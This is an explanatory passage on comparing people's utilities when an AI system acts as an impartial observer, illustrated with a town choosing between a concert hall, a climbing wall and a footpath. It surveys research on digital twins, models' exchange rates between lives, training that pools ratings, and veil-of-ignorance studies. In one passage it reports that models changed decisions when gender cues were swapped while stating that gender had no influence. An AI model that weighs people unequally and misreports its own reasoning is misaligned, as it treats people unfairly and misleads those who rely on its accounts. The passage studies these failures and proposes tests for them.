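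The two studies measured accuracy differently, so we can't compare their scores directly. But Park and colleagues asked mostly about lasting attitudes, which a long interview is likely to touch on, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about many unfamiliar situations. A question about a proposed concert hall is closer to the second kind.

Peng and colleagues also show how predictions can be wrong about each person but right about the difference between them. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, and their twins answer 3 and 5. Both answers are one point too high, but their order and the two-point difference are correct. An observer could tolerate this error, because adding the same amount to everyone's number doesn't change how they compare. An error that affects Ana more than Ben is much worse, and the study found some sign of this, since the twins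 were more accurate for richer and better-educated people.

### Relying on stereotypes

A model can predict fairly well on average by treating people as typical members of their groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from the real people's answers, but by only 0.132 from those of simulations that used only demographic facts. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

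In the town, Ben might be seventy, and few people of that age climb. If a system lowered his score for the wall from 9 to 7 for this reason, the wall's total would be 10 and the hall would win with 11.

Asking the person more questions seems to reduce the problem, as it does with human observers. Park and colleagues checked whether simulated answers agreed more with the person or with a prediction from the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations that used a short self-description agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Those that used a full interview and survey agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points. The gap in accuracy between education groups also fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, and between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6, though the gap by religious attendance grew slightly.

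An AI system can be accurate on average without capturing how individuals differ. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality scores and looked separately at people with unusually low or high scores. Many models had a low average error simply because they stayed close to typical answers.

Predicting groups is a different task from predicting individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that, without interviewing anyone, correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups on opinion surveys 84.3% of the time. The town could use such a system to guess whether older residents want the hall more than younger ones do, but the system would still have very little information about Ben.

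### What choices leave open

Suppose that a system can predict perfectly what Ana or Ben would do when offered any gamble. It has learned that the footpath's utility is 1/6 of the way up Ana's scale and 3/7 of the way up Ben's.

David's and Elena's tables both still fit the data, and so does any table that multiplies David's numbers for Ben by a positive number k. David's table has a k of 1 and Elena's has a k of 2. A million more choices by Ben, or choices by a million other residents, would fit both tables equally well. If the system produces a single table, something other than the data has fixed k, perhaps a rule that everybody's scale runs from 0 to 1 or a default setting in the software.

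People sometimes choose differently when asked the same question twice, and one might hope that this would reveal how much they care. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use a standard model of such choices. An option's utility varies randomly around an average μ with standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If Ben picks the wall over the footpath 84% of the time, the fraction inside the brackets is about 1. Doubling all his averages and all his standard deviations leaves the fraction the same. So we could use Ben's wavering to compare him with Ana only if we assumed that their utilities vary by equal amounts, and Elena has no reason to accept that.

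Caradonna and Raines quote a 1957 remark by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that we seem to lack an "outside thing" against which to measure both people's utilities. One reply is that a suitable rule doesn't need one. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives a unique set of weights on people from their vNM preferences alone. An AI system could apply this rule and give the town a definite answer. But David and Elena could both accept the calculation and still disagree about whether Ben gains more from the wall than Ana loses. The weights come from the rule's axioms, and someone has to defend those axioms as a way of comparing people.

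The system could also ask residents to compare Ana's position with Ben's directly. Their answers would be evidence only of the k each resident uses, so the town would again need a way to combine the judgments of observers who disagree.

### Reports, behaviour and physiology

A better reply is that choices aren't the only evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben rate how satisfied they would be on a scale from 0 to 10, and both answer 9 for their favourite project. This supports David's table if a 9 means the same for both. Elena can object, as a sceptic might about the dialysis patients' moods, that Ben's 9 stands for a much stronger feeling. Even if she is wrong, the ratings settle who is better off only if welfare consists in satisfaction.

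Comparing people by their behaviour raises a similar problem. If Ben would queue for three hours to use the wall and Ana would queue for one to hear a concert, Ben cares more, provided that an hour of queuing is equally burdensome for both. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) shows how hard it is to define equal treatment here. The study compares national income with the money values that models put on people's time in different countries. With one wording of the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave $25 for most countries. By the study's measure, this overvalues time in 98.1% of African countries, because their incomes are low. Someone who thinks an hour of life matters equally everywhere would call the same answer fair. According to the study, a model's answers don't have to follow income.

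Physiological measurements, such as heart rate or brain activity, appeal most to hedonists, who can treat them as signs of how strong a pleasure is. Preference-satisfaction theorists could use them only if the measurements tracked the strength of desires. Both have to assume that the same signal indicates the same strength of pleasure or desire in different people.

Any of these assumptions would fix k, and some are reasonable. An AI system could help by finding which signals rise and fall with a person's own reports. But this only compares Ben on one day with Ben on another. To compare Ben with Ana, the system's designers have to supply an assumption about what the signals mean and a theory of welfare that makes them relevant.

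### A system without human feelings

Harsanyi's similarity postulate seems to exclude an AI observer, because it relies on the observer being like the people observed. We have no good reason to think that a language model enjoys a good dinner as people do, so it can't use its own enjoyment as a guide to theirs.

This is a serious problem if comparing people means simulating them, as Goldman thought. A person who simulates Ben relies on having a mind like his, while a language model relies on patterns in what people have written, which can lead it away from how people really behave. Peng and colleagues found that the answers of twins with full information were closer to those the model gave with no information about anybody (an average difference of 0.175) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). The gym-goers made a similar error when they judged the lost hikers' thirst by their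 own, but the model falls back on a generic answer. The twins also often answered factual questions perfectly when the real people did not.

But the postulate can also be about Ana and Ben. Any observer should then assume that two people with similar bodies, histories and behavior have similar feelings. An observer doesn't have to be human to apply this rule. On Mongin's reading, Harsanyi's observer works from psychological laws anyway, and a machine could do that at least as well as a person. The system's lack of human feelings therefore seems less damaging than it did at first. But the system would still be using the postulate because people had told it to, or because it had picked the assumption up from their writing, so its use of the postulate would not be further evidence that the postulate is true.

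### Exchange rates between lives

An observer must also give equal weight to people whose interests are equally strong. Mazeika and colleagues tested how models weigh people by asking which of two outcomes they preferred and requiring them to answer only "A" or "B". They fitted a utility function to each model's choices. For outcomes such as saving N lives in a given country, they used the curve

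U(N) = a ln(N) + b

with separate values of a and b for each country. They could then work out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, this means that b is higher for Japan by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a.

The curve's shape is also odd for an impartial observer. Going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred, so later lives count for much less, even within a single country. But the shape may partly reflect the method, which measures utility by how reliably a model picks one option over another.

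An exchange rate of ten to one could come from treating Japanese lives as longer or better, or from giving the same welfare more weight when a Japanese person has it. The weights in Harsanyi's aggregation theorem have the same ambiguity.

The result may also depend on forcing the model to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the test with an option to express indifference, and GPT-4o then valued lives in different countries equally. If a model usually breaks ties in one direction, that could explain why it picks ten Japanese lives over ten American ones, though not why it would directly choose one life over nine. But an exchange rate calculated from fitted curves doesn't have to match any choice the model actually made.

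In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no setting. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same, but the exchange rates typically shifted by a factor of 2.47. That would be enough to change the town's decision, since dividing Ben's original numbers by 2.47 puts the hall ahead of the wall by 9.8 to 6.6. The choice should not depend on whether the system was writing an essay or a news story.

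Researchers also disagree about whether these choices reflect stable values at all:

- *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) looks at which tasks models choose to do and confirms that more capable models have more coherent preferences.
- *Incoherent Values?* (2026) changes the outcomes step by step and finds models less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues had reported.
- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) finds that models do no better work when offered outcomes they rank highly than when offered outcomes they rank low, even if the fitted utilities are far apart.

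A system can therefore express clear preferences when asked to compare people, even if those preferences don't guide its other work. That may not matter for an observer whose only job is to make comparisons, but sensitivity to wording matters a great deal.

Other tests change only who is involved. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), swapping the man's and the woman's roles in a dilemma changed some decisions in all seven models tested, often while the model reported that gender had no influence. The effect was larger in close cases. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), all six models rated violence for a greater good as more acceptable against a man than against a woman. The direction of bias can also vary between models. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly favoured both Black and white people on balance, while DeepSeek-V3.2 leaned slightly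 against both.

### Weights built in by training

Training can determine how much weight an AI system gives each person, even if nobody intends it. Developers commonly ask many people which of two answers is better, fit a single score to the pooled replies, and train the system to get high scores. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that some writers use Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to justify giving an AI system a weighted sum of people's utilities as its objective, and argues that pooling preferences in practice often matches that ideal poorly.

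In the town, for example, suppose 52 residents have Ana's preferences and 48 have Ben's, and each compares every pair of projects once. In every pair, 52 of the 100 replies favour the project Ana prefers, so the fitted scores put the hall first and the wall last. But the wall has the higher total on the observer's table, 588 against the hall's 564. The replies record which project each resident prefers but not how much it matters to them. If Ben's group sent in twice as many replies, the wall would come first, though nobody's welfare would have changed.

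Pooled ratings therefore weigh people by how many comparisons they make, and treat a slight preference like a strong one if both people always answer the same way. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes a related point about economics, where adding up the utilities of a varied population forces the analyst to compare people's units. (Raters are also often judging whether an answer is accurate or polite, which may have little to do with their own welfare.)

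One can choose the weights more deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues drew citizen profiles from US census data, simulated an assembly of those citizens and trained a model to match the assembly's preferences, which reduced the model's political bias. This method also makes it easier to see who counts, but the town would still have to check that the simulated citizens weren't stereotypes and decide how to compare the strengths of their preferences.

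### Choosing the system's rule behind a veil

People could instead choose a principle for the system without knowing how it will affect them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tried this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), which reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group that harvested trees for money, and some positions had many more trees than others. An AI assistant could help either the worst-off members or the members with whom it would collect the most trees. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before learning their position, and others chose afterwards.

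Those who didn't know their position were more likely to help the worst off. Their odds were about nine times as high in the first study and a little over twice as high in the two largest studies. The effect remained when participants knew that the other players were computer programs, but was no longer clear when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B". In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained about half the variation in their choices, and their attitudes to risk explained 6.5%.

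The choices were also fairly stable. In the second study, the researchers asked some participants who had chosen to help the worst off to choose again from a position where this would cost them money. Of those who had first chosen without knowing their position, 66% made the same choice again, compared with 30% of those who had known it.

These are good reasons to use a veil of ignorance when choosing a rule for an AI system. But everyone in the game earned the same bonus for a tree, so participants never had to judge whether a tree was worth more to one player than another. Like Vickrey's veil, this one hid people's positions but not their tastes. The town's residents could use the same procedure to decide whether a system should favour the highest total, which means the wall, or the worst-off person, which means the footpath. The system would still need a table to apply either rule.

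### Checks to run

The failures described above suggest some tests for any system that offers to fill in the table:

- Compare its predictions with answers it hasn't seen, and with predictions from demographics alone. Look separately at people with unusual tastes and at poorer and less-educated residents.
- Exchange Ana's and Ben's names, sexes and backgrounds while keeping their situations and tastes the same. The numbers should move with the tastes.
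- Ask the same question in several settings, with and without an option to call two positions equal, and change the size of a benefit in small steps. A larger benefit should never lower a person's number.
- Multiply Ben's row by 2 and see whether any of the system's data fit worse. If none do, ask the designers what assumption fixed the relation between the rows.
- Find out whose ratings went into training and how many each person gave.

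The system should also report how far its recommendation depends on k. On David's table, the hall's total is 9 + 2k and the wall's is 3 + 9k, so the wall beats the hall whenever k is greater than 6/7, and it also beats the footpath at those values. David, who uses 1, and Elena, who uses 2, can therefore both accept a recommendation to build the wall, but Clara, who uses 1/2, can't. If the system gave only its final answer, she might think the system had evidence that she was wrong, when it had only assumed a different k.
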